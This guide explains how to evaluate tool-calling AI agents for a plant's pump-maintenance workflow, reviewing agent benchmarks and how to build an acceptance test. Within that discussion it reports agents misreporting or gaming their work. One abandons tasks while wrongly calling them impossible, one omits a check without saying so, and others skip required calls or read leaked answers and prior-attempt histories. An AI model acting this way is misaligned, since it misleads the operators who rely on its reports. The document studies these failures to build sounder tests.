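After the first failed call in ToolBench-X, every model most often called the same function again, in 44 to 76% of runs depending on the model. How often a model retried was only weakly related to how well it performed, since a retry solves a brief network failure but not a changed schema.

Retrying a write is riskier, because a call that timed out may still have succeeded. The agent should check whether the reservation already exists before it repeats `reserve_part`.

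GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake in *ComplexMCP*, which simulates random failures. It often abandoned a task after an error that it could have worked around, and claimed that the task was impossible. Its low number of calls in the table above reflects this.

The benchmark's main scores don't show how much of the models' shortfall comes from these random failures, because the failures are part of the test. They also count all failed runs the same way. In a plant, an agent is right to stop before `book_shutdown` if the production schedule is unavailable, as long as it reports what it has and hasn't booked. Scoring such safe stops separately would make the results more useful.

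### Jobs that start with old data

The most widespread failure that Li and colleagues found in *ComplexMCP* was that agents assumed they were starting from an empty system. This error can occur even when every function works. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana from an earlier session. The agent added the new items without checking the cart and bought the banana too.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in 32 applications with 604 functions. Two-thirds of the tasks start with existing data, such as a full inbox or a course with dozens of students. The requests are short and vague, as real ones often are, and the agent has to work out the details from the data. In one task, which is very close to industrial work, the agent looks for overdue customer tickets in a database, finds the manual that explains how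 to handle them, and writes to the managers and customers accordingly.

Toolathlon grades only the outcome of each task, using a separate script for each one. In October 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks and took about 20 steps per task. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 20.1%. Several generations of models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The tasks are still a good template for a plant's own test, because they combine long chains of steps with untidy data.

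### What the pump agent would face

How often each of these conditions occurs will differ between plants, but the job itself suggests which ones to expect:

| Condition | In the pump job | Can the plant avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many unneeded functions | the agent also serves purchasing and quality control | yes, by offering only the twelve functions for this kind of alarm |
| Functions hidden behind a search | the plant has thousands of functions | usually, for the same reason |
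| Visible failures | the maintenance system is down for a backup | no |
| Silent failures | a sensor is stuck, or nobody has recorded a used part | only partly, with checks on the data |
| Conflicting sources | the maker's vibration limit differs from the plant's own | yes, if a rule says which one counts |
| Work already in progress | someone booked a repair for the same pump last week | no |

Large tool collections are therefore the smallest problem for a job this predictable. A written procedure would help further, because it supplies the plan and can name the functions. It would help the agent detect a wrong reading only if it included a check for that.

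The last row in the table also shows a gap in the plan for the job. None of the twelve calls checks for an existing work order, so an agent that followed the plan perfectly could book a second technician, a second bearing and a second shutdown for a pump that is already due for repair. The plant should add a call that lists open work orders for the pump, and include a few pumps with open orders in its test data.

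## Benchmarks built from industrial procedures

A plant that has repaired the same kind of pump many times probably has a standard operating procedure for the job. Part of it might look like this:

```
4. Check for open work orders on the same machine. If there is one,
   add the alarm to it and stop.
5. If vibration is well above the maker's limit, book the next possible
   shutdown. Otherwise, book the next planned one.
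6. If the part is out of stock, inform purchasing before you create
   the work order.
```

With this text, the agent no longer has to invent the plan, and it would notice a repair that someone booked last week. But it still has to take the right branch at each step, decide what counts as "well above", and use the right machine number throughout. Tests built from written procedures mostly measure these abilities.

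### How experts and a model built SOP-Bench

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Bench*, turned 13 business procedures into tests, from aircraft inspection to customer service. The revision of February 2026 has 2,411 tasks, and its scores are not comparable with those of the 2025 version. Experts and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared the work:

1. An expert drafts the procedure and describes what a successful request involves.
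2. The model lists the data fields that the job needs, such as smoking status with the values "never", "former" and "current".
3. The model rewrites the procedure to fit these fields.
4. The model generates cases, including failures and borderline values. Each case contains the input, the result of every function call and the correct decision.
5. The model writes the function schemas and the code behind them.

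Experts check the output of every stage. The finished functions are mocks, which look up a stored result instead of operating a real system. This makes the test easy to repeat, but no call changes anything.

Nandi and colleagues then made the material harder by adding redundant passages, ambiguous instructions, irrelevant data fields and functions that nearly duplicate others. In the rewriting stage, they also prompted the model to use advanced jargon, long technical sentences and cross-references, and to avoid lists. Real procedures are often badly written, but a plant can tidy one up before giving it to an agent, so some of the difficulty in SOP-Bench is avoidable in practice.

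### Registering a patient

The patient intake procedure shows what a task looks like. The agent has six functions, with which it checks the patient's insurance and prescription cover, works out a lifestyle risk and an overall risk, checks the pharmacy, and registers the patient. The lifestyle risk is a sum of points:

| | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | | never | former | current | |
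| Alcohol | | none | occasional | moderate | heavy |
| Exercise per week | 5 or more times | 3–4 times | 1–2 times | none | |

One sample patient smokes, drinks moderately and exercises once or twice a week, for a total of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points. This patient has valid insurance and a medium risk level, and the correct outcome is a successful registration. For another patient with 6 points, valid insurance and a high risk level, the correct outcome is a failure.

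No rule in the procedure explains the difference. The agent must confirm that the lifestyle risk is "within parameters", but the procedure doesn't give the parameters or the number of points at which a risk becomes high. A clerk would know these limits or ask a colleague, but the agent has to guess which of the levels that the functions return are acceptable.

Most agents managed this without trouble. Nine of the 17 combinations of model and agent design with a published score registered every patient correctly.

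The schema for the lifestyle function mistakenly requires a nine-digit patient number, but the sample patients' numbers have six digits. A real system that enforced the schema would reject all of them. The mock evidently doesn't enforce it, or a score of 100% would have been impossible.

### Two agent designs

Nandi and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old, with two simple agent designs. The function-calling agent receives the procedure and the case, makes calls through the model's built-in format and stops after at most 10 rounds. The ReAct agent writes a thought before each call and reads the result before the next thought, for up to 15 rounds. It must make at least one call before it answers.

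With Claude 4 Opus, the best model in the comparison, the ReAct agent completed 72% of the tasks on average and the function-calling agent 68%. The ReAct agent took a third longer. On single procedures, the choice of design made far more difference:

| Procedure | Model | Function-calling agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inspection | Claude 4.5 Opus | 23% | 97% |
| Aircraft inspection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 13% |
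| Detecting faked web traffic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 37% |
| Detecting faked web traffic | Claude 4 Opus | 79% | 60% |

The two rows for aircraft inspection show opposite results, so the design has to suit the model as well as the procedure. A plant that changes either one should repeat its tests.

Nandi and colleagues also stress that newer models were not always better. With the ReAct agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63.3%, below the older Claude 4 Sonnet at 68.7%. With the function-calling agent, the two were almost level, at 67.5% and 67.8%. The ReAct gap is a good reason to test an upgrade, but it is weak evidence that models had stopped improving at following procedures, because the newer model may just have been a worse match for this ReAct prompt.

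### Which procedures were hard

The best score on a procedure ranged from 100% to 58%. Three experts also rated how hard each one is for people:

| Procedure | Functions offered | Experts' difficulty rating (1–10) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 6 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 6.7 | 99% |
| Referral fraud, complex version | 6 | 8.7 | 98% |
| Dangerous goods | 5 | 5.0 | 87% |
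| Customer service | 10 | 9.0 | 79% |
| Warehouse inspection | 12 | 4.7 | 69% |
| Content flagging | 4 | 7.7 | 60% |
| Video annotation | 26 | 9.7 | 58% |
| Business verification | 8 | 8.3 | 58% |

Claude 4 Opus handled the complex fraud procedure almost perfectly, although the procedure has 28 steps, 12 decision points and seven possible outcomes. It scored about as well on a simpler version with three outcomes, but took 34 to 52% longer on the complex one. A model can therefore manage many branches if the text defines each one precisely.

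Warehouse inspection is the opposite case, easy for people and hard for agents. The main reason turned out to be a broken function.

Surplus functions explain some of the poor results on video annotation, where the agent has 26 functions but needs only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score with the ReAct agent rose from 20.8% to 37%, but it still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks. Newer models performed well despite hundreds of unneeded functions in *ComplexMCP*, but many of the extra functions here do nearly the same job as the right one. For example, some offer another method of detecting objects. These near-duplicates are probably the ones to remove first.

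### Clearer text

How much of the failure comes from the wording of the procedures? Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this by rewriting them. The new versions use "must" and "should" in a fixed sense, name the function and parameters for each step, and state every threshold and exception. Step 5 of the pump procedure might become:

```
5a. You MUST call get_manual_limits with the asset_id from get_alarm.
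5b. If the latest reading is more than 1.5 times the limit, you MUST book
    the next possible shutdown.
5c. Otherwise, you MUST book the next planned shutdown. If none is planned
    within 30 days, stop and report this.
```

On 12 of the procedures, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 61% with the original text and 83% with the rewritten text. Adding a description of the functions to the original text raised the score by less than one percentage point, and adding only the words "must" and "should" did very little in early trials. The improvement seems to come from the thresholds and the exact link between steps and functions.

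Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Schabert and Peters corrected some of the procedures after trial runs on the same tasks. Still, the 22-point gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst Claude models in either original agent design. A plant can probably gain more by clarifying its procedure than by switching between good models.

### Right answers without the procedure

SOP-Bench checks only the final decision, so Schabert and Peters also checked whether the agent had called at least half of the functions that the case required. In business verification, many correct answers came from agents that had called fewer than half of them. The agent must either approve the company or escalate the case to a person, so a guess has a fair chance of being right.

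As a remedy, Schabert and Peters kept the procedure on a server that released one step at a time. The agent had to report the result of each step before it received the next. The table shows how often four models got the right answer while also making enough of the calls, and what share of their correct answers in business verification were shortcuts:

| Model | Right and followed, whole text at once | Right and followed, step by step | Shortcuts, whole text at once | Shortcuts, step by step |
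|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.0% | 67.5% | 44% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 79.0% | 49% | 0% |
| GLM 5 | 84.8% | 82.0% | 31% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.5% | 83.8% | 48% | 0% |

Shortcuts were worst in business verification. Across all 12 procedures, they made up only 2 to 7% of the correct answers. But a plant cannot tell from an answer whether it came from a shortcut, and an approval without the checks behind it is useless to an auditor.

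Step-by-step delivery nearly eliminated the shortcuts, but the larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points if we count all correct answers, however the agent reached them. The small model gained 2.3 points by the same count, which could be chance, so most of its gain in the table comes from replacing shortcuts with proper runs. Each task also cost two to three times as much.

The effect varied between procedures. The average score rose by 40 points in the detection of faked web traffic, where agents had often skipped steps, but fell by 22 in video classification. Schabert and Peters attribute such losses to branching, since an agent that sees only one step cannot see where a branch leads. The pump procedure branches too, so a plant might let the agent read the whole text but still require a report after each step. Schabert and Peters didn't test this combination.

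The step reports also helped find errors in the procedures. The customer service procedure listed the conditions for escalating a case before those for closing it as resolved, so agents escalated cases they had already solved. Swapping the order reduced the loss caused by step-by-step delivery from 14 points to 4.

Their measure of following a procedure is lenient because it ignores the order and arguments of the calls. An agent that called every function with the wrong pump number would count as having followed the procedure. Under a stricter rule that requires every expected function, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed the procedure slightly less often when they received it step by step than when they received the whole text. SOP-Bench doesn't list the calls that each case needs, so it's hard to tell which measure is more accurate.

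### The barcode function that ignored the barcode

The warehouse procedure begins with a barcode check. If the barcode doesn't match the order, the agent must classify the delivery as a wrong item and return it. Schabert and Peters found that the mock function behind this check never looked at the barcode. It used the order number instead:

```
po_number % 2 == 0    →  the barcode matches
```

Every even order number therefore passed and every odd one failed. The values in the answer key were generated independently and disagreed with these results in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7%.

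DeepSeek V3.2 followed instructions more closely when it received the procedure one step at a time, but it scored 45% that way and 57% when it received the whole text. It scored higher with the whole text because it read the expected barcode result from the input data, which should not have included it, instead of calling the function.

Five of the scores that Nandi and colleagues report for this procedure, including the highest, 68.7%, are above the 58.7% ceiling. Unless their version of the function differed, those agents must have reached some answers without relying on it. Experts had checked the code by running it, which would confirm that the function returns an answer but not that the answer matches the key.

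### Tracing orders in SupChain-Bench

The tasks in *SupChain-Bench* are longer and closer to everyday office work. One of the benchmark's two parts consists of 435 knowledge questions on subjects such as customs, warehousing and cross-border shipping, which the agent answers without calling functions. Three language models drafted, criticised and rewrote the questions, and experts kept only the questions they all approved.

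In the orchestration part, a user asks about an order, and the agent has to trace it through a simulated database. One customer order may lead to several fulfilment orders, each with several warehouse orders. The written procedure tells the agent to find all of them, check the status of each fulfilment order, look up the reason for any cancellation or error, and then check every warehouse order. In one example, a user asks about a cancelled order whose goods are already on their way:

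| Calls | What the agent looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | related orders | one fulfilment order with three warehouse orders |
| 2 | status of the fulfilment order | cancelled |
| 3 | who cancelled it | the seller |
| 4 | reason for the cancellation | the buyer no longer needed the item |
| 5–6 | first warehouse order, status and errors | in transit, no errors |
| 7–8 | second warehouse order, status and errors | delivered, no errors |
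| 9–10 | third warehouse order, status and errors | **the agent never made these calls** |

The agent stopped two calls early and didn't say that it had left one order unchecked. The records also contradict each other about who cancelled, which an employee would want to know.

The easiest questions take fewer than 15 steps and the hardest more than 25. That is more than the pump job needs, but the dependency depth is only three or four, compared with nine for the pump, because the agent can do most of the remaining lookups in any sequence once it has the list of related orders. The main difficulty is continuing until every order is done.

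### With and without the procedure

The orchestration scores differ enormously between models that know about equally much. In this table, the knowledge scores are from tests in which the model could read a relevant document:

| Model | Knowledge | Orders, no procedure | Orders, with procedure | Orders, *SupChain-ReAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 35.7% | 84.7% | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.2% | 25.5% | 84.7% | – |
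| GPT-4.1 | 82.8% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 20.4% | 16.3% | 40.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.7% | 26.5% | 34.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 11.2% | 37.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 80.7% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 33.7% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered the knowledge questions about equally well, but only GPT-5 could use the procedure. A test of maintenance knowledge would therefore be a poor way to choose a model for the pump job.

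The procedure helped GPT-5 most with the longest questions, where its score rose from 14.3% to 88.6%. DeepSeek-V3 improved on the shorter questions but stayed at 11.4% on the longest. *SupChain-Bench* attributes much of the difference between models to persistence. Many followed the first part of the procedure, then stopped once they had enough for a plausible answer.

The scores without the procedure probably understate the models' ability. The checker compares the agent's results with an answer key, which a script created by carrying out the procedure and recording everything it retrieved. An agent that has never seen the procedure has no reason to look up the error details of every warehouse order, so it may lose marks even if it answers the user's question correctly. The rise from 35.7% to 84.7% therefore partly measures how much the procedure helps and partly how well it explains what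 the answer key contains.

Missing warehouse statuses were the most common error, accounting for 4,215 of about 6,600 cases. Some occurred because agents skipped a warehouse order, as in the example. In others, the status appeared under a different field name, which may be more a formatting error than a misunderstanding. Another agent wrote `fulfillment` instead of `fulfillment_id` in a call and gave up after receiving an error message instead of correcting the name.

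*SupChain-ReAct* is meant to work without a written procedure. The model answers the question in five separate ReAct runs, and the most common final answer is used. This raised Claude 4 Opus's score from 26.5% to 75.5%, far above its score with the procedure. *SupChain-Bench* concludes that models can work out a procedure themselves.

The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the new method changes the agent's loop and gives it five attempts, while the agents with the procedure used a different loop and had one attempt. Nobody tested five ReAct runs with the procedure, which might have done better still. GPT-5-mini with the written procedure got the highest score in the benchmark, 86.7%.

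Voting also works only because all the functions are read-only. If five runs of the pump agent each called `reserve_part`, they would reserve five bearings before the vote began. A plant could have several runs diagnose the fault and vote on the diagnosis, then have a single run reserve the part.

### Chillers and work orders in AssetOpsBench

IBM's *AssetOpsBench* is the test closest to the pump job. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with reliability engineers for 18 months to write its 141 requests about data-centre cooling equipment. The requests follow the stages of maintenance work under international standards, from setting up a machine's records to responding to a fault, but the agent gets no step-by-step procedure.

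Four specialist agents do the work, with more than 15 functions between them:

| Specialist | What it does | Closest pump calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | fetches readings from four chillers and two air-handling units | `get_sensor_history` |
| Time series | forecasts readings and detects anomalies | `check_anomaly` |
| Failure modes | links faults to the sensors that would reveal them | `get_failure_modes` |
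| Work orders | analyses maintenance records | `create_work_order`, in part |

A coordinating agent either calls the specialists one by one as it goes along or writes a plan for them to carry out. Of the 141 requests, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several. Each request is a single message, although some researchers think real operators mostly ask a series of questions.

Much of the data is real. It includes 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years of operation. Such data is very rarely public. Patel and colleagues examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one that contained work orders or similar operational context.

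Real data contains problems that a test author might not think to include. One request is for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 in the last week of April 2020. The agent can make valid calls to find the right sensor, fetch the readings and run the forecast, but the readings for the previous days are all zero because the chiller was switched off. The correct response is that there isn't enough data for a forecast, so an agent that reports a consumption of zero fails.

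A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, judges the answers. For each request, it has an expert's description of a good response, which for Chiller 9 includes the right machine, the right week and the reason no forecast is possible. It gives three scores between 0 and 1, for completing the task, retrieving the right data and verifying the result. A separate check compares the agent's plan and calls with reference steps. Using a model as the judge suits open questions better than an exact answer key would, but the scores depend on how well the model assesses a long technical answer.

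Patel and colleagues opened the benchmark as a public competition, which has drawn over 500 agents. They also report on 162 unpublished requests about other equipment, such as hydraulic systems and metro trains. They report an expert-verified correctness of over 90% on the 42 requests that come from live use. This result is encouraging for maintenance work, but outsiders can't check how difficult those requests were.

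Access to industrial functions doesn't guarantee a better answer. In FactoryBench, an agent built on GPT-5.1 scored 2.9 points below the same model without any tools. The difference is within the margin of error, so the tools brought no measurable benefit or harm. A plant can easily run the same comparison on its own questions. If a model does equally well without its functions, either the functions are poor or the questions don't need them.

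### How close they come to real work

None of the three main benchmarks tests whether an agent leaves a company's records in the right state. Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench, which has 507 business tasks, was designed to do so and is useful for comparison:

| Benchmark | Typical calls per request | Functions and data | Does the agent change data? | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOP-Bench | roughly 3 to 12, judging by the functions needed | mock functions, model-written data | no, the functions return stored results | compares the final decision with a key |
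| SupChain-Bench | under 15 to over 30 | simulated order database | no, it only reads | compares the retrieved facts with a script's |
| AssetOpsBench | – | simulated environment, largely real data | mostly reads and analyses | language model with experts' criteria, plus reference steps |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | – | simulated services that keep their data | yes | inspects the changed data |

AssetOpsBench is the best match for a plant because it uses sensor data and maintenance records. It tests the diagnosis in the pump job well but barely tests the booking. SupChain-Bench resembles the work of a back office that answers questions about orders. Its procedure comes from people who do this work, but its questions are less natural because language models wrote them from the retrieved records. A question may therefore already contain most of the facts the agent is supposed to find. In the example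 above, the user already knows that the order is cancelled and that the goods are in transit or delivered.

SOP-Bench covers the widest range of office work and is the most useful for studying how an agent reads a procedure. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, is a related test with 397 cases taken from 23 real business procedures. It separates cases with many options at one point from cases with deep branching. It has no functions to call, so it tests whether a model picks the right branch but not whether the model can carry out the steps.

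Simulated functions leave out many problems that occur in daily use. Schabert and Peters note that SOP-Bench's mock functions never time out, limit the number of calls or change their schemas. The tests with deliberately faulty tools suggest that such problems would lower the scores considerably.

When one model writes the data, the functions and the final text of the procedure, the cases tend to fit the procedure's branches, because the model derived them from it. In a plant, some of the most difficult cases are ones that whoever wrote the procedure never thought of, such as an alarm from a pump that the plant replaced last month but never removed from its records. The prompt for SOP-Bench's data asked for borderline cases and violations, but the procedure covers those too.

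The most serious omission for the pump job is that mocks don't keep state between calls. Microsoft gives the example of a travel agent that confirms a request for a quiet hotel room but never enters it in the booking. A checker that reads only the reply would pass this run. With a mock, even a checker that looked at the calls would miss some errors, because `reserve_part` would return the same confirmation every time, so an agent could reserve three bearings for one repair and still get full marks.

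## Building an acceptance test from one's own workflow

The public benchmarks cover parts of the pump job, but none can show whether an agent leaves a particular plant's records in the right state. A plant can find out with an acceptance test, a set of its own cases that an agent must pass before it may do the job.

### Collect real cases

The maintenance system already contains most of what the test requires. For each past vibration alarm, the tester needs the planner's request, the data as it stood then, and the correct outcome.

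Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This works well during development, when each change to the agent tends to have a large effect. But a collection of known failures can't show how often the agent will fail on ordinary alarms. The plant needs a random sample of past alarms to estimate that rate.

A random sample can miss rare situations. If 2% of alarms come from pumps that no longer exist, a sample of 59 alarms has a 30% chance of containing none of them. The plant should therefore add hand-picked cases for the rare branches and score them separately from the random sample. These are some of the branches in the pump job:

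| Situation | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Worn bearing, part in stock | one reservation, one work order, one shutdown, one message |
| Repair already booked | alarm added to the open work order, no other change |
| Part out of stock | purchasing informed before the agent creates the work order |
| Vibration more than 1.5 times the limit | next possible shutdown instead of the next planned one |
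| Pump removed last month | no change, and a report that explains why |

The planner's original decision isn't always correct. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so two planners should work through each case separately. If the planners disagree, the written procedure is probably unclear, and it is better to fix the procedure before testing an agent.

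### Build a copy that resets

The agent needs systems in which it can book shutdowns without stopping a real line, and every run has to start from the same data. There are several ways to provide them:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stored replies | cheap and repeatable | a second reservation looks just like the first |
| Simulated services that keep their data | every change is visible, and resetting is easy | someone has to program the plant's rules |
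| Test installation of the real software | realistic rules and error messages | slow to reset, and it may still send real messages |

Simulated services are probably the best choice for the pump job, because it has only a few write functions. Some of their replies are worth comparing with those of the real software.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a useful model. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe this software and the benchmark of 507 tasks that they built with it. The tasks come from five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Each offers the agent between 27 and 38 functions and a written policy of up to 3,700 words. The average task takes between four and nine actions, depending on the organisation. According to Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure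 whether agents finish the job*, each run goes through these stages:

1. The software starts fresh copies of the MCP servers that the task needs and loads the starting records.
2. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls functions through a proxy, which passes on only the permitted ones.
3. The proxy asks each server what has changed.
4. The checker examines these changes.
5. The proxy shuts the servers down, even if the run crashed.

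The servers have functions, hidden from the agent, for loading records and reporting changes. Each run has its own session, so several can happen at once without affecting each other.

Data left over from earlier runs can make an agent look better than it is. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of previous attempts. A plant could easily make a similar mistake by testing the agent on an alarm from last year with a copy of the maintenance system that includes everything up to today. The agent could then look up the work order that the planner wrote for that alarm. The tester should delete all records from after the alarm from the copy, and set the clock to the day of the alarm so that "the next planned shutdown" always means the same date.

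### Define the correct end state

For the case of the worn bearing, the checker might contain these conditions:

```python
order = only(added("work_orders"))       # fails unless there is exactly one
part  = only(added("reservations"))
stop  = only(added("shutdowns"))
note  = only(added("messages"))

assert order.asset == "P-204" and part.number == "004821"
assert order.technician in qualified_and_free(order.start, order.end)
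assert order.end <= deadline
assert stop.line == 3
assert stop.start <= order.start and stop.end >= order.end
assert note.to == "shift supervisor" and note.start == stop.start
assert nothing_else_changed()
assert completed_calls("book_shutdown") == 1
```

The last two conditions cover forbidden side effects. An agent that also changed another pump's work order would fail the first. The second, the call count, catches an agent that books the wrong line and then cancels. The wrong team might already have started to empty its machines before the cancellation.

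ThinkingBox uses a simpler and stricter method, comparing a digital fingerprint of the whole database with that of the expected one, so any stray change fails the run. But this allows only one correct end state per task, so Li and colleagues had to leave out workflows with several defensible outcomes. The pump job can go to any qualified technician who is free, so checking individual conditions suits it better, although the tester may forget a condition.

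Checking the agent's reply or its list of calls would be easier but much less reliable. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some data and finished with a normal-looking closing message. In 67%, the last function result contained no error either. The database comparison found unwanted extra changes in 43% of the failures and missing changes in 25%.

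The planner needs an accurate report as well as a correct database. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the checker does not check the final message, so an agent could do the job correctly, describe it wrongly and still pass. In the other 30, a language model checks a narrow point in the message, such as whether the agent warned the guest that a room preference is not guaranteed. For the pump, the plant could require the agent to put the work order number and the shutdown time in fixed fields, which a program can compare with the booking.

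Anthropic recommends partial credit for jobs with several parts. This is useful during development, since an agent that diagnoses the fault correctly but forgets to send the message is closer to working than one that misdiagnoses the fault. But an acceptance test should pass or fail the job as a whole.

### Test the checker before the agent

Faulty checkers are common. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes and seven had flaws in their tasks.

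**Some checkers pass an agent that does nothing.** Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct result is an unchanged database. The pump test would have the same problem with the removed pump, so that case should also require the agent to report that the pump no longer exists.

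**Some checkers reject good work.** Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found that the checker rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive agent program, its score rose to 95%. Microsoft warns that a checker that requires a fixed list of calls would also reject good runs, such as one where the agent retries a failed read.

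A few scripted trial agents can expose most of these faults before the plant spends money on a model:

| Trial agent | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the reference solution | passes every case | the case is impossible or the answer is wrong |
| Takes another valid route and picks another free technician | passes every case | the checker is too narrow |
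| Does nothing | fails every case | an unchanged database is enough to pass |
| Makes the right bookings and one stray change | fails every case | the checker overlooks side effects |

Real agents may still find solutions that nobody expected. Opus 4.5 solved one τ²-bench task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The checker marked the solution as a failure, although the result was better for the customer. When this happens in a plant, someone has to decide whether to allow the new solution or close the loophole in the procedure.

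### Add missing data and tool faults

The test should also include cases in which something goes wrong. For each one, the tester has to decide what a good agent would do:

| Change to the case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The alarm record has no pump number | no writes, and a report of what is missing |
| `check_stock` times out once | the normal end state |
| The production schedule stays unavailable | no shutdown, and a report of what is still open |
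| `reserve_part` works, but its reply gets lost | exactly one reservation |
| The latest sensor readings are a week old, as their dates show | no shutdown based on them, and a report |

If a test case contains a fault, the agent must have some way to notice it. If old readings carried today's date, for example, even a perfect agent would accept them, and the case would test the plant's data checks instead of the agent.

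The tester can write the faults by hand or introduce them at random. One deliberate fault per case makes failures easier to explain. Random faults produce combinations that nobody thought of, but the tester needs to choose their rate carefully. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each eligible step, so longer jobs contain more faults. At a rate of 10% per call, 72% of twelve-call jobs would contain at least one (1 − 0.9^12). The study also fixes the random seeds, which lets a tester compare methods under matched faults.

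How long a fault lasts also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) models its faults on incidents from 1,774 MCP software projects and makes them permanent, temporary or intermittent. A plant can take the types and frequencies of its test faults from its own error logs.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) lets developers test remedies for faulty function replies. The software records the real functions' replies during a normal run, then repeats the run with one of 12 types of fault inserted in a reply. Developers can then switch on a remedy and repeat the run with the same fault. Of five agents tested, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. On outdated data, that agent still succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever the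 remedy.

If the agent departs from the recorded run, AgentCheck sends the agent's later calls to the live functions. In the pump case, the agent may then book a real shutdown, so a plant should connect AgentCheck to the resettable copy.

### Run each case several times

An agent that books a repair correctly once may fail the next time it receives the same alarm. Sierra introduced *pass^k* with τ-bench to measure this consistency. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. *pass^k* is much stricter than pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

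Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose both succeed in 90% of all runs:

| Agent | Pattern of failures | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | every case has an independent 10% chance of failure in each run | 90% | 0.9^8 ≈ 43% |
| B | the same tenth of the cases always fails, the rest always succeed | 90% | 90% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of the tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard and all failures independent, it would have done so on about 2%.

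To estimate pass^k for one case, run it n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes c. The estimator is:

```
C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of these groups that contain no failure. If the pump agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose 8 runs, and 9 of these leave out the failed run. The estimate is 9/45, or 20%. The tester then averages the estimates over all cases.

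The estimator is correct on average, although 20% looks low for an agent that succeeded in nine runs out of ten. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, it will succeed in all ten runs 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%; in nine runs 39% of the time, which gives 20%; and in eight runs 19% of the time, which gives 2%. Weighted by how often they occur, these estimates average 43%, which is the true value.

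A simpler formula, (c/n)^k, is too optimistic with so few runs, averaging about 55% in the same example. But it can still distinguish between weak agents, while the standard estimator gives zero for every case with fewer than k successes.

Pass^k is the chance that an agent handles the same alarm correctly in all k trials, not the chance that it gets through the next k alarms without a mistake. The next eight alarms will be different ones, and if they arrive at random, agents A and B both have a 43% chance of handling them all correctly. Agent B's advantage is that its failures are predictable. The plant can find out which kinds of alarm agent B always gets wrong and send those to a person, whereas agent A might fail on any alarm.

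### What twenty runs per task showed

Li and colleagues ran 18 models on every ThinkingBox task 20 times, or 10,140 runs per model. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
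| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

(The paper also gives pass^20 as a percentage. It says that it uses the optimistic formula throughout, but the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241/507, the strict result. The task counts are therefore safer for comparing models.)

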